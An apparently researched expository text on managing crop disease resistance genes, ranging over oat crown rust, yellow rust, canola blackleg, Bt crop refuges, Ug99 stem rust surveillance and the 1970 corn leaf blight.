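| *Pc58* | Southern United States | 12% | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| *Pc59* | Southern United States | 26% | 71% | 30% | 25% |
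| *Pc40* | No known commercial variety | 93% | 75% | 78% | 55% |

Virulence to the first four genes was most common where farmers grew oats carrying them, as the plan predicted. But almost all the Texas samples could overcome *Pc40*, although no known commercial oat carried it, so assigning *Pc40* to the north would have achieved almost nothing. The zone plan works only if virulence to a gene stays rare where no crop carries that gene, and in crown rust it often does not stay rare.

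The separation was also incomplete. Several Midwestern varieties as well as Canadian ones carried *Pc38* and *Pc39*, and Canadian breeders were already working with *Pc58* and *Pc59*. Breeders in each region had a good reason to use any gene that still worked locally, and the 1969 proposal had only invited them to agree on limits.

Buckthorn was probably the larger obstacle, because crown rust still reproduced on it every year in the Midwest and did not have to migrate. Chong and colleagues identified 92 races among 119 samples from the upper Midwest, compared with 48 among 100 from Texas and Oklahoma. Northern oats therefore face a local population that recombines its virulence genes, as well as spores blown in from Texas. *Virulence frequencies in oat crown rust in the United States* (2008) found distinct northern and southern populations, but the same virulences occurred in both.

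Pathogens can also spread between fields of the same crop grown for different uses. *Long-Term Studies of Puccinia coronata f. sp. avenae in Australia* (Park, 2025) describes how crown rust quickly adapted to resistance genes from wild oats that breeders had put mainly into grazing oats in Queensland and northern New South Wales. The rust moves freely between grazing, hay and milling oats, so using a gene in grazing oats can make it ineffective in milling oats.

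### Britain's diversification tables

Britain left the choice to individual farmers and gave them information. Since 1967, the country's cereal virulence survey has tested fungus from diseased leaves to see which varieties each race can infect. Advisers used the results to draw up tables of diversification groups, to help farmers keep yellow rust from spreading between neighboring wheats.

Farmers Weekly's *New yellow rust groupings will help spread the risk* describes a scheme that sorted wheat varieties into groups numbered DG0 to DG4. A grower looked up the group of the first-choice variety, then read off the risk of rust spreading from it to each possible companion. The groups changed as the fungus changed. JB Diego, then the country's best-selling wheat, had no settled group one year and moved into DG1 the next, after it had resisted new races in the field.

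NIAB (2014), the crop research organization that ran the survey, announced in June 2014 that the yellow rust population had become too complex to sort varieties into more than two groups. One group held the varieties whose adult plants resisted every known race, and the other held all the rest. Two varieties in the second group might well be susceptible to the same races, so farmers could no longer use the table to choose a safe pair from that group. NIAB advised growers to include some varieties from the resistant group.

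In 2025 a new strain of yellow rust overcame *Yr15*, a resistance gene in many of Britain's leading wheats. According to Rothamsted Research's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat*, more than half of the wheat area became potentially vulnerable, including the three most widely grown varieties. Farmers Weekly's *How wheat growers can stay ahead of yellow rust* reports that Beowulf's resistance score fell from 9 to 4 in a year and Dawsum's from 9 to 5. Farmers who grew these varieties had chosen high-scoring wheats, as most advisers would recommend. A table of variety pairings can help a farmer avoid a bad combination, but it doesn't limit how much of the country relies on one gene.

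### Rotating resistance in Australian canola

Blackleg, the main disease of Australian canola, is easier to manage locally because the fungus survives on the stubble of the previous crop. Spores from the stubble infect young plants nearby, and cankers later cut through the base of the stem. A farmer's choice of variety can therefore expose the spores to different resistance from last year's.

The canola industry learned that it needed to distribute resistance genes across regions and years when the variety Surpass 400 lost its resistance to blackleg. Breeders released it in 2000 as the most resistant canola available, but its protection came from a single gene from a wild relative (Li, Sivasithamparam and Barbetti, 2003, *Breakdown of a Brassica rapa subsp. sylvestris Single Dominant Blackleg Resistance Gene*). Plants with cankers appeared in 2002, and by 2003 the fungus had overcome the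 gene across about 50,000 hectares of South Australia.

Salisbury proposed rotating sources of resistance, an approach modeled on the way farmers alternate herbicides to avoid resistant weeds. Growers would also keep each crop 500 meters from stubble with the same resistance, to avoid the densest spores. Australian researchers now sort varieties by their major genes into seven groups, labeled A, B, C, D, F, H and S. Group A, for example, carries *Rlm1* and Group B carries *Rlm4*. Many varieties belong to several groups.

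Marcroft, Van de Wouw and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of rotation of canola (Brassica napus) cultivars*, tested the rotation of resistance genes by exposing potted canola to infested stubble. Fewer plants died when the stubble came from a variety with different resistance genes than when it came from one with the same gene. This is good evidence that rotation reduces disease in the next crop, but it doesn't establish how much longer the genes stay effective.

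Each year, researchers also sow varieties from every group at monitoring sites and score the disease at the end of the season. The Australian Oilseeds Federation (2018) reports more than 6,000 fungus samples collected from 2000 to 2017. Ware's (2015) results for South Australia in 2014 show why the advice has to be local. At Yeelanna, blackleg was unusually severe on Groups B and D, whereas at Riverton it was severe on Group S and moderate on A and D. At Wanilla it was severe on A, B, D and S, so a grower there could not avoid severe disease by switching among those four groups.

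Monitoring has prevented at least one failure. Van de Wouw, Marcroft and colleagues report in *Breakdown of resistance to the fungal disease, blackleg, is averted* (2014) that resistance in canola can fail within three years of extensive sowing. Their tests in 2011 found that the variety Hyola50 was at high risk on the lower Eyre Peninsula but not elsewhere. Growers were warned in 2012, and commercial crops avoided the breakdown. The scheme is voluntary, but a grower who follows it gets healthier canola the next year, whereas a northern oat breeder who gave up a gene to protect Texas would have gained little directly.

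### Refuges for insect-resistant crops

Insect-resistant corn and cotton are the main case in which the law came to regulate how farmers deploy resistance genes. Bt crops carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and produce proteins that kill certain caterpillars and beetle larvae. Farmers in the United States began planting them widely in 1996, and regulators feared that insects would soon evolve resistance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required farmers to plant refuges, areas of the same crop without the Bt gene. From 2000, corn growers had to plant at least 20% of their corn as refuge in the Corn Belt and at least 50% in cotton regions.

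A refuge works together with a high dose of toxin, which EPA's advisers defined as 25 times the amount needed to kill susceptible larvae. This dose is meant to kill insects that carry only one copy of a resistance gene. Insects with two copies survive, but they are very rare, and a nearby refuge supplies plenty of susceptible mates. Their offspring inherit one resistant copy and die on the Bt crop.

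The dose matters a great deal. Suppose that one gene copy in a thousand confers resistance, so that about one insect in 500 has a single resistant copy and one in a million has two. Suppose also that a fifth of the crop is refuge, resistance does not reduce fitness, and adults mate at random.

| Effect of the Bt crop on insects with one resistant copy | Generations until half of all copies confer resistance |
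|---|---|
| Kills them (high dose) | About 250 |
| Does not kill them (low dose) | About 6 |

An insect with two generations a year would take more than a century in the first case and three years in the second. Without a refuge, even a high dose would fail almost at once, because only resistant insects would survive and they would mate with one another.

The refuge strategy has worked well against the European corn borer. In 2010, William Hutchison and colleagues estimated that the pest's decline had been worth $3.2 billion over 14 years to corn growers in Illinois, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and that about three quarters of this gain came from corn without the Bt gene. Refuges therefore became less costly. The insect's first practical resistance to one of the Bt proteins appeared in Nova Scotia, Canada, in 2018.

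However, the Bt corn sold from 2003 against western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots, did not deliver a high dose. Aaron Gassmann and colleagues reported in 2011 that rootworms had become resistant in Iowa fields where farmers had grown the same Bt corn for at least three years in a row.

The clearest contrast in the use of refuges involves pink bollworm, a cotton caterpillar. Arizona growers planted refuges, and the insect stayed susceptible until a campaign that included releasing sterile moths eliminated it. India also required refuges, but few farmers planted them. The insect had overcome one Bt protein there by about 2010 and cotton with two proteins a few years later. Missing refuges may not explain the whole difference, because India's cotton also differed in other ways, including its long growing season and hybrid seed.

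Compliance was also a problem in the United States. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, calculated from industry reports that one in four Bt corn growers broke at least one refuge rule in 2008. The EPA later let companies mix 5% non-Bt seed into some corn seed with several Bt proteins. This makes noncompliance almost impossible, but larvae can crawl between the two kinds of plant and get a partial dose.

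In 2023, Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops. They found resistance that reduced a crop's effectiveness in 26 of 73 combinations of pest, country and toxin, up from three in 2005. In 30 others, the pest had not become less susceptible.

Refuges would do much less against rust. They work against insects because insects mate in every generation, so resistant survivors pair with susceptible partners. A rust strain that overcomes a resistance gene makes copies of itself all season without mating, so a susceptible refuge would slow its spread only by supporting competing strains. The refuge would also release spores onto neighboring crops.

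### Pyramids, mixtures, mosaics and rotation

These cases use the same few ways of arranging resistance genes. Planting varieties with different resistance genes in different fields is called a mosaic, and the oat zones are a mosaic on a continental scale.

| Strategy | Where the genes are | What holds the pathogen back | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | All in every plant | It needs several new virulences at once | Other crops that carry the genes singly |
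| Mixture | In different plants in a field | Many spores land on plants they cannot infect | Complex races |
| Mosaic | In different fields or regions | Spores that leave a field may land on the wrong crop | Fast growth inside each uniform field |
| Rotation | In different years | Last year's successful race meets a new gene | Virulence that persists when it is not needed |

Pyramids look most effective in theory. If one spore in a million can overcome each of two unrelated genes, only one in a million million can overcome both. Whether that is rare enough depends on the number of spores. Hayes, in *Smarter deployment of disease-resistance genes critical for safeguarding world's food supplies*, reports that rust spores in the worst North American epidemics of the 1950s numbered in the sextillions, or at least 10²¹.

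| Genes in the pyramid | Spores that can overcome all of them | Expected number among 10²¹ spores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.001 |

These figures are a worst case, because susceptible wheat produced most of those spores and nearly all of them died without reaching a leaf. Even so, the figures suggest that two genes may not be enough when rust is widespread across a continent.

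The advantage also disappears quickly if farmers grow varieties with only one of the genes. Suppose a variety with only gene A is popular enough that half the spores can already overcome A. Those spores need just one more mutation to attack the two-gene pyramid, so one spore in two million can now do so, 500,000 times as many as before. That is about half as many as could attack a variety with only gene B.

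In 2005, Jian-Zhou Zhao and colleagues reported a greenhouse experiment with diamondback moths on Bt broccoli. After about two dozen generations with one-toxin and two-toxin plants growing together, the moths had overcome both types, but few or no moths survived where only two-toxin plants grew.

Breeders now use contracts to prevent this mistake. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *New oat ready for active duty against crown rust disease*, breeders can obtain two oat lines with stacked crown rust resistance, CDL-111 and CDL-167, only under a material transfer agreement. The agreement is meant to keep the stacked resistance effective when breeders cross the lines with commercial varieties.

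Comparing the strategies in the field is much harder, because resistance usually fails through rare events that may need thousands of hectares and many years to appear. Mundt and colleagues wrote in 2002 that no properly controlled experiment had measured whether combining methods makes resistance last longer. Their observations in Oregon suggest that growing a gene on a modest area does not always make its resistance last. In a wheat variety named Gene, resistance to septoria tritici blotch failed before the variety had covered 15% of the region's wheat area.

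One study found some evidence that mixtures slow adaptation. Researchers collected the blotch fungus from mixtures of a susceptible and a partly resistant wheat and from pure stands of the same varieties, then tested it on those varieties in a greenhouse. Fungus from the mixtures caused disease on 9.1% of the leaf area on average, compared with 12.4% for fungus from the pure stands.

### Simulated landscapes

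Mathematical models can simulate an epidemic thousands of times under different plans, but early models comparing mixtures, pyramids and rotation produced no consensus.

In 2018 Loup Rimbaud, Julien Papaïx and colleagues published landsepi, a computer model that simulates the spread of a fungal disease across a landscape of fields over many growing seasons. In the model, plants become infected, spores blow between fields, mutations produce new races, and most of the fungus dies between seasons. The user chooses which resistance genes to deploy in each field and year, and the model calculates how much disease occurs and how long the fungus takes to overcome each gene.

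One study compared pyramids, mosaics, mixtures and rotations as ways to deploy two resistance genes against cereal rusts. When mutations to virulence were rare, the pyramid lasted longest. When they were common, the other three strategies could delay a race that overcame both genes for longer, because in a pyramid a double mutant can infect the whole resistant crop without competition. All four strategies controlled disease about equally well in the short term. After the fungus had overcome both genes, rotation gave the best control.

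A gene that lasts longer therefore doesn't necessarily reduce disease more. A 2023 study using landsepi found the same for adult-plant resistance, which takes effect only as the plant matures. Weak, late-acting genes lasted because they put little pressure on the fungus to adapt, but they gave little protection. Stronger genes could reduce disease for a while even if they failed quickly.

Ramsès Djidjou-Demasse, Benoît Moury and Frédéric Fabre modeled plant viruses in 2017 and reached a different ranking. In most of the situations they modeled, mosaics did at least as well as pyramids, and planting three to five genes in different fields usually gave good control. Mosaics did poorly when most infections came from within the same field, because a uniform field offers no protection against a strain already adapted to it. Cereal rust spores mostly land near their source, so this exception matters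 for wheat and oats.

Marta Zaffaroni and colleagues added sexual reproduction to the landsepi model in 2024. Mating helped the fungus combine virulences in mosaics and mixtures, where strains that had each overcome one gene were common enough to meet. Under most conditions, this did not change which strategy performed best in the model. In 2025 the same group simulated a perennial crop, based on grapevines and downy mildew, and found that growing single-gene varieties in the same landscape as a pyramid usually reduced the pyramid's benefits.

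Rimbaud and colleagues reviewed 69 modeling studies in 2021 and found that the models differ, among other assumptions, in whether strains adapted to the resistance already exist before farmers plant it. The arithmetic for pyramids assumes they do not. Breeders can test for such strains only by sampling the pathogen, and the *Pc40* results show how badly they could misjudge a gene by considering only whether anyone had grown it.

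## Ug99 wheat stem rust and international rust monitoring

In 1998 wheat breeders in Uganda found stem rust on lines carrying *Sr31*, a resistance gene that had previously stopped every known race of the fungus. The South African pathologist Zacharias Pretorius and his colleagues tested the spores and in 1999 identified a new race, which became known as Ug99.

Breeders had moved *Sr31* into wheat on a piece of rye chromosome that also carried resistance to leaf rust and yellow rust, so they used it in varieties all over the world. Kenyan farmers had grown *Sr31* wheat since 1982, and from 1993 they planted one such variety on a large area. Wheat grows in Kenya all year, so the rust there always has a host.

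Ug99 apparently arose when two strains fused on a wheat plant and exchanged whole nuclei, rather than by mutation alone. Feng Li, Melania Figueroa and colleagues reported in 2019 that one of its two nuclei is almost identical to a nucleus in an old African strain.

### How much wheat was at risk

According to *Long‐term surveillance reveals hybridization by nuclear reassortment and intercontinental spread*, Ug99 could infect more than 80% of the lines bred by the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), the institute in Mexico that supplies breeders worldwide. The 2011 review *The emergence of Ug99 races of the stem rust fungus* reported that 90% of varieties grown worldwide were susceptible. For North America, Gill, Conley and colleagues (2026), in *Stem rust resistance in North American spring wheat to Ug99*, cite tests in which 85 to 90% of varieties and breeding lines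 were susceptible to Ug99 and other East African races.

Researchers get such figures by exposing wheat seedlings in a greenhouse or adult plants in a field nursery to the race and counting the lines that develop rust. These tests give the fungus ideal conditions, so they can't show how likely an epidemic is on farms. A count of varieties also gives a rarely grown one the same weight as one that covers millions of hectares.

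Estimates based on climate are lower. *Identification of wheat stem rust resistance genes in wheat cultivars* cites a model in which 66% of the world's wheat area has a climate that suits stem rust. *Virulence and genetic analysis of Puccinia graminis tritici in the Indian sub-continent* estimates that almost 7 million hectares in central and southern India, less than a quarter of the country's wheat land, are highly prone to the disease.

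Cornell University led an early project against the rust, and its planners predicted losses of 25 million tonnes of wheat a year by 2016. They assumed a 10% loss in affected regions and called this very conservative, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation funds anti wheat rust drike*. But at that rate, losing 25 million tonnes would require rust in regions that grow 250 million tonnes, about two fifths of the 2008 world harvest reported in the same article.

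### Borlaug's warning and the screening nurseries

Norman Borlaug began warning governments and donors about Ug99 in 2005. The Global Rust Initiative, later renamed the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative, formed that year to coordinate the response. Colorado State University's *Cereals and Pseudocereals* describes the initiative's main tasks as monitoring the rust, screening wheat and barley in Kenya and Ethiopia, and finding new sources of resistance.

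Breeders can't release Ug99 into open fields in countries it hasn't reached, so they send seed to nurseries at Njoro in Kenya and Debre Zeit in Ethiopia. According to Gill and colleagues, nursery staff sow each line in short rows beside spreader rows of susceptible wheat. At Njoro, they inject the spreader rows with spores.

Seedling tests are faster and use one race at a time, which helps identify a line's resistance genes, but they miss partial resistance that appears only in adult plants. Among 383 spring wheat lines from Minnesota's breeding program, only about 3% resisted the original Ug99 race as seedlings, but several lines that were susceptible as seedlings had little rust in the African nurseries. Gill and colleagues traced part of this field resistance to one chromosome region and made a DNA marker for it, so breeders can select for the region without testing every plant in Africa.

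The initiative's breeders have produced hundreds of resistant varieties, according to Aarhus University's *Successful surveillance results in early first detection of Ug99 in South Asia*. They advised against releasing a new resistance gene alone, for the same reasons that favor pyramids, and recommended combining several genes or using partial resistance.

### From a rusted leaf to a warning

Survey teams stop at wheat fields, record the location and the amount of rust, and put infected leaves or stems in envelopes. By the end of 2009 a shared database held records from more than 3,000 survey sites, and 15 countries were sending data regularly. CIMMYT maps the results on a public website, Rust Tracker.

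Laboratories have to identify the race of each stem rust sample, but many samples arrive dead. *First Report of Ug99 Race TTKTT of Wheat Stem Rust* (Nazari, Al-Maaroof and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 survey in Iraq that collected 27 samples. Seven were still viable, which was enough to detect a member of the Ug99 group in Iraq for the first time.

To identify a race, technicians grow spores, usually from a single pustule to avoid mixing races, on susceptible seedlings. They then test the spores on 20 standard wheat lines, as in leaf rust surveys. Each race has a five-letter name, and each letter records the results for four lines. The original Ug99 is TTKSK. TTKTT differs in its fourth letter because it also infects the line with *SrTmp*, and in its fifth because it also infects the line with *Sr24*.

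The seedlings need eight to ten days to grow and the rust about two weeks to develop, so one round takes more than three weeks, not counting the time to revive and multiply the spores. Identifying and reporting the first find in Nepal took much longer. In early November 2023, surveyors collected rusted wheat at two sites in the mountain district of Dolakha, where farmers were growing it out of season as fodder. The Global Rust Reference Center in Denmark had the samples by November 25. Patpour, Justesen and Hovmøller (2024) matched DNA from the dried leaves to the Ug99 group, then grew living spores from both sites and identified them as TTKTT. Their paper, *First report of Ug99 Wheat Stem Rust*, is dated March 28, 2024, almost five months after the surveyors collected the leaves.

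Heaton, Acevedo and Hodson (2025), in *Global Research Network Gains Time in the Race Against Wheat Rust*, say the early find bought vital time for control. It did lead to more surveys, and Aarhus University reports no stem rust in the 2023/24 season in Nepal's main crop or in Pakistan, India, Bangladesh or Bhutan. Luck also helped, because farmers had cut the infected fodder by December and planted crops such as potatoes, which stem rust doesn't infect. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization's notice, *First report of Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici Ug99 in Nepal* (2024), describes the cutting as a measure against spread, but the laboratory had only just received the samples, so it is at least as likely that farmers were simply harvesting as usual.

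A portable DNA test from Britain's John Innes Centre could shorten the wait. According to the centre's *MARPLE diagnostics*, the test uses a handheld sequencer to read the parts of the fungus's genome that differ between strains, and it can identify a strain within 48 hours of sampling. Nepal has used it for yellow rust since 2022, and in July 2024 Nepali researchers ran South Asia's first trials of it on stem rust. They identified samples from Khumaltar as Clade IV, a genetic group outside Ug99, and the Danish laboratory got the same result. The test identifies a lineage but doesn't directly show which resistance genes the rust can overcome, so laboratories still need living spores to detect a new mutation within a known lineage.

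The last step is forecasting. The University of Cambridge (2024) developed a model that combines a map of susceptible wheat, the likely path of spores on the wind and the weather where they land. Advisers can then warn farmers in time to spray. The forecast depends on race identification, because the map is wrong if a new race can infect a variety marked as resistant.

### Fifteen variants

FAO's *Status Summary* (2010) listed seven variants in the Ug99 group, all thought to have arisen by single mutations. CIMMYT's *Status Summary* (2021) listed 15, found in 11 African countries and in Yemen, Iran and Iraq. Nepal brings the number of countries to 15, and Gill and colleagues still counted 15 variants in 2026. The table shows which of four important resistance genes some of these races can overcome. It also includes TKTTF, a race outside the group.

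| Race | First found | *Sr31* | *Sr24* | *Sr36* | *SrTmp* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTKSK (original Ug99) | Uganda, 1998 | Yes | No | No | No |
| TTKST | Kenya, 2006 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TTTSK | Kenya, 2007 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| TTKTT | Kenya, 2014 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TKTTF (not Ug99) | Caused the 2013 epidemic in Ethiopia | No | No | Yes | Yes |

TTKST caused epidemics in Kenya in 2007, a year after its discovery. Breeders had considered *Sr24* one of the better replacements for *Sr31*.

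Researchers define the Ug99 group by ancestry, so it includes three variants, out of 15, that can't overcome *Sr31*. Other lineages can also acquire this virulence. *Identification of Sr67, a new gene for stem rust resistance in KU168-2* describes the race TKHBK, found in Spanish fields surrounded by barberry, which can overcome *Sr31* and three other genes.

### The Digalu epidemic of 2013

Ethiopian farmers turned to the wheat variety Digalu after a yellow rust epidemic in 2010. Digalu resisted both yellow rust and the original Ug99, and soon became the country's most widely grown wheat. Its resistance to Ug99 came from one gene, *SrTmp*.

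In November 2013 stem rust broke out on the wheat variety Digalu in the Bale and Arsi zones of southern Ethiopia, and losses in some fields were close to 100%. In an analysis of 64 samples published in 2015, Pablo Olivera and colleagues found that TKTTF was the only or main race in 31 samples taken in the two zones after the epidemic began. They also recovered the original Ug99 from 15 samples, but at low frequencies.

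Surveyors had collected TKTTF in early October, before the epidemic. But identifying the race would have taken at least several weeks, and farmers couldn't change varieties mid-season. Only fungicide could have saved the crop, for farmers who could get and afford it.

The epidemic was more clearly a failure of variety choice. Digalu resisted Ug99, but its resistance relied on a single gene, *SrTmp*, and farmers had planted the variety very widely. TKTTF, the race that destroyed Digalu, can't overcome *Sr31*, so wheat with both *Sr31* and *SrTmp* would have resisted TKTTF and the original Ug99. That combination would not have lasted long, however, because by 2014 Kenya had Ug99 variants that could overcome both genes.

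The Debre Zeit nursery has since used TKTTF in its mix of spores and planted Digalu in its spreader rows. In 2016 and 2017 the Njoro nursery used only races from the Ug99 group, so breeders needed results from both nurseries. In the tests by Gill and colleagues, 82% of the Minnesota lines resisted TKTTF as seedlings, while about 3% resisted the original Ug99.

### Why no global epidemic came

No wheat disaster on the predicted scale has followed. The Cornell project had forecast a loss of 25 million tonnes in 2016, but the world harvested a record wheat crop that year.

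People who worked on the response to Ug99 credit surveillance and resistant varieties. Farmers in several countries at risk replaced much of their most vulnerable wheat. In India, for example, they largely stopped growing PBW343, an *Sr31* variety that had covered millions of hectares. But PBW343 had also become susceptible to yellow rust, so many would have replaced it even without Ug99.

There is also good evidence that the early forecasts were too high. Ug99 reached Iran in 2007, when few resistant replacements were available, and no epidemic swept from there across Asia. Much of Asia's wheat also ripens in weather that is too cool or too dry for stem rust to build up. North America has had no Ug99 epidemic because the race hasn't arrived there, not because farmers grow resistant wheat. Most of the North American wheat that researchers have tested remains susceptible.

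Ug99 did cause major epidemics in eastern Africa in the 2000s, according to *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains*, and other races, including TKTTF and TTRTF, have since caused epidemics in Africa and Europe. The most likely explanation for why losses were smaller than forecast is that the forecasts overstated how quickly Ug99 would spread and how often the weather would favor it, while new varieties reduced the damage in East Africa and made South Asia less vulnerable. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because there was no comparable region where Ug99 arrived, the weather suited it and farmers kept growing their old varieties.

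Future losses are uncertain for similar reasons. *A crop disease without borders*, a 2026 policy brief from CGIAR, the research network that includes CIMMYT, estimates that stem rust could put 1 to 2.6 million more people a year at risk of hunger through 2050, and up to 10 million in the worst years. The figures come from an economic model based on loss estimates by eleven wheat experts. The model compares a world with stem rust to one without it, so the figures don't measure how much hunger monitoring or breeding would prevent.

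### Funding in 2025 and 2026

CGIAR argues that no single country has enough reason to pay for stem rust control, because much of the benefit goes to others through the wheat trade. A few donors therefore pay most of the cost. The Gates Foundation and the British government provided $7.3 million for Wheat DEWAS, an early-warning project for East Africa and South Asia (CIMMYT, *Wheat pathogen surveillance system set to expand through new investment*, 2023).

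The United States had funded other parts of the system through its aid agency, USAID. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze agricultural research funding at 17 university labs (Marshall-Genzer 2025, *Cuts to USAID hurt American agricultural research*). One of them, David Hughes's lab at Penn State, had supported the extension of the portable DNA test to stem rust. The lab received a stop-work order at the end of January.

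According to Alcorn's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026), CIMMYT lost about 40% of its budget, roughly $80 million, as other donors also cut back. *As US Pulls Back, CIMMYT Urges India to Lead Global Food Security* (Agro & Food Processing) reported that CIMMYT's director general, Bram Govaerts, had warned that the shortage could cripple disease surveillance by the end of the year.

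In February 2026 CIMMYT welcomed a $40 million award from the US government, about half of what it had lost (CIMMYT 2026). The award also covers maize and wheat breeding, genetic resources and digital tools, so only part of it will go to surveillance. In May CIMMYT and Cornell announced the Global Wheat Health Alliance, which will test wheat for disease resistance and breed lines with several kinds of resistance for South Asia and East Africa. Milling MEA's *Global Wheat Health Alliance launched to shield wheat from advancing disease* puts the alliance's funding at $2.7 million from the Gates Foundation and the British government, for three years of work that includes training at least 100 scientists.

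## The 1970 corn leaf blight, United States policy and gene banks

Ug99 was dangerous because it overcame a resistance gene, but American corn was vulnerable in 1970 because breeders had put one trait into most of the crop to save labor. The trait made the plants highly susceptible to a new race of a minor fungus.

### Hybrid seed without detasseling

A corn plant has its male flowers in the tassel at the top and its female flowers in the ears. To make hybrid seed, a company plants rows of two inbred lines side by side and lets only one shed pollen, so that every seed on the other line has the intended parents. For decades, crews pulled the tassels off the seed-bearing rows by hand.

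In the 1950s breeders began using corn from Texas that produced no working pollen. The trait comes from the DNA of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. A corn plant inherits mitochondria only from its mother, through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Breeders could therefore put any inbred line into Texas cytoplasm by pollinating a Texas plant, and then its descendants, with that line. The new line needed no detasseling. Farmers need pollen in their own fields, so the other parent usually carried genes that made the hybrid fertile.

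Other sources of male sterility existed, but plants with the Texas type stayed sterile in hot weather (Shike, *When the Corn Died*). An estimated 85 to 90% of the corn grown in 1970 had Texas cytoplasm (Bauer, *The Corn Blight Problem*), though a seed company researcher whom Shike interviewed remembered about 80%. Farmers could choose among many hybrids with different nuclear genes, but most had the same mitochondria. Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, wrote that spring that "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform."

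### Race T

Southern corn leaf blight, caused by the fungus *Bipolaris maydis* (formerly *Helminthosporium maydis*), had seldom done much harm in the United States. Race T was different because it made a toxin that binds to a protein found only in the mitochondria of Texas-cytoplasm corn and opens holes in the mitochondrial membrane. The cells lose their energy supply and die, and the fungus feeds on the dead tissue. The same protein is linked to pollen failure, so breeders could not remove the susceptibility to the toxin and keep the male sterility. Victoria's crown rust resistance had caused the same problem in oats 25 years earlier.

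Some warning signs preceded the 1970 epidemic. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns 2017) traces race T to a mutation that researchers discovered in the Philippines in 1961. *Altered Harvest* (Doyle 1985) describes a mysterious ear rot on a few seed farms in Illinois and Iowa in the summer of 1968. Hooker noticed symptoms of the blight in the fall of 1969, but by then the seed for 1970 was already in storage.

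According to Bauer, the disease moved through Florida, Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and other southeastern states between late February and June 1970. Moist winds then carried huge numbers of spores to Kentucky, Tennessee and eastern Missouri, and later to Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and eastern Iowa. By late August the blight had reached Minnesota, Michigan and Ontario. In favorable weather it could kill a susceptible plant's leaves in 10 to 14 days. It also rotted ears and weakened stalks, causing many plants to fall over.

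The cause was easy to see in a field planted with a hybrid that lacked Texas cytoplasm. Terry Williams, then a new researcher at the seed company Pioneer, had given his father enough of the seed to plant 15 acres near Vincennes, Indiana. Williams told Shike that the field stood out so much that farmers drove from all over to ask what his father had done differently.

### How much corn was lost

The usual estimate is that the blight destroyed 15% of the crop. That figure is the shortfall from the July 1 forecast of 4.8 billion bushels, or 83.1 bushels an acre. By December the estimated yield was 71.7 bushels an acre, and the harvest was about 700 million bushels below the forecast. Severe drought in the western Corn Belt caused part of the shortfall, though it also held back the blight there, so the blight's own share was probably somewhat smaller than 15%.

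GAO's *The Department Of Agriculture Can Minimize The Risk Of Potential Crop Failures* (1981), an audit by Congress's investigative office, put the blight's cost to farmers at $500 million to $1 billion. Bruns gives $1.0 billion, or at least $6 billion in 2015 dollars. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* estimates a loss of 16%, worth about $8 billion today.

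Shike writes that the disease "ravaged" an estimated 25% of the crop, but does not define "ravaged". The figure is probably the share of the crop that the blight damaged badly. It can't be the share of grain lost, because a 25% loss would have been 1.2 billion bushels, far more than the whole shortfall.

### Changing the seed in two seasons

Seed companies could respond quickly because they still had their inbred lines in normal cytoplasm, which race T did not attack severely. They used these lines to pollinate the male-sterile versions, which make no pollen and can't reproduce on their own. The companies had to multiply the normal-cytoplasm lines, including in winter nurseries, and go back to pulling tassels.

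Seed companies could not replace all the susceptible seed in one winter. Shike reports that in 1971 the industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half a crop. Some farmers had to plant seed saved from their own hybrid fields, which yields less than new hybrid seed. Companies also sold new hybrids without the usual long testing.

Purdue University and its partners tracked the blight in 1971, with field observers scoring it every two weeks along flight lines across the Corn Belt. By late August, about 55% of the corn area had slight or mild infection and only about 5% had severe infection. Yields that year were the highest recorded up to then. Except in the deep South, farmers had planted 5 to 20% more resistant seed than expected, much of it in the areas hit hardest in 1970. But Bauer considers weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant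 early, and cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August held the fungus back until much of the crop was nearly mature.

By planting time in 1972 the problem was over. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, notes that the average yield that year was 10% above the previous record. *Reconsidering the Lessons* credits the epidemic's quick end to careful public research, and Hooker's group did identify the cause before the 1970 harvest. However, a second warm, wet summer would probably have done serious damage in 1971, when much of the crop was still susceptible.

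The same article disputes the common view that breeders made a grievous error, arguing that the epidemic was an unlucky result of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient. This is fair to the breeders who first adopted Texas cytoplasm, since they did not know of its weakness, but it is less convincing as a defense of using it in more than 80% of the crop. Nobody could have predicted race T, but if farmers had planted half as much Texas cytoplasm, the blight would have had far fewer plants to attack.

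### The Academy's 1972 report

The National Academy of Sciences asked a committee whether other crops were in the same position. The committee's 1972 report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, found that a few varieties dominated almost every major crop. The table shows some of its figures for 1969, as given in *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), a reassessment by the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm.

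| Crop | Leading varieties counted | Share of the crop's land |
|---|---|---|
| Peas | 2 | 96% |
| Peanuts | 9 | 95% |
| Potatoes | 4 | 72% |
| Corn | 6 (inbred lines used in hybrids) | 71% |
| Sweet potatoes | 1 | 69% |
| Rice | 4 | 65% |
| Dry beans | 2 | 60% |
| Soybeans | 6 | 56% |
| Cotton | 3 | 53% |
| Wheat | 9 | 50% |
| Sugar beets | 2 | 42% |

Farmers could choose from 269 wheat varieties, but nine of them were planted on half the wheat land. The committee recommended broadening the genetic base of the major crops. But its table of varieties would not have revealed the problem with Texas cytoplasm, because lines counted as different can share the feature that a pathogen attacks.

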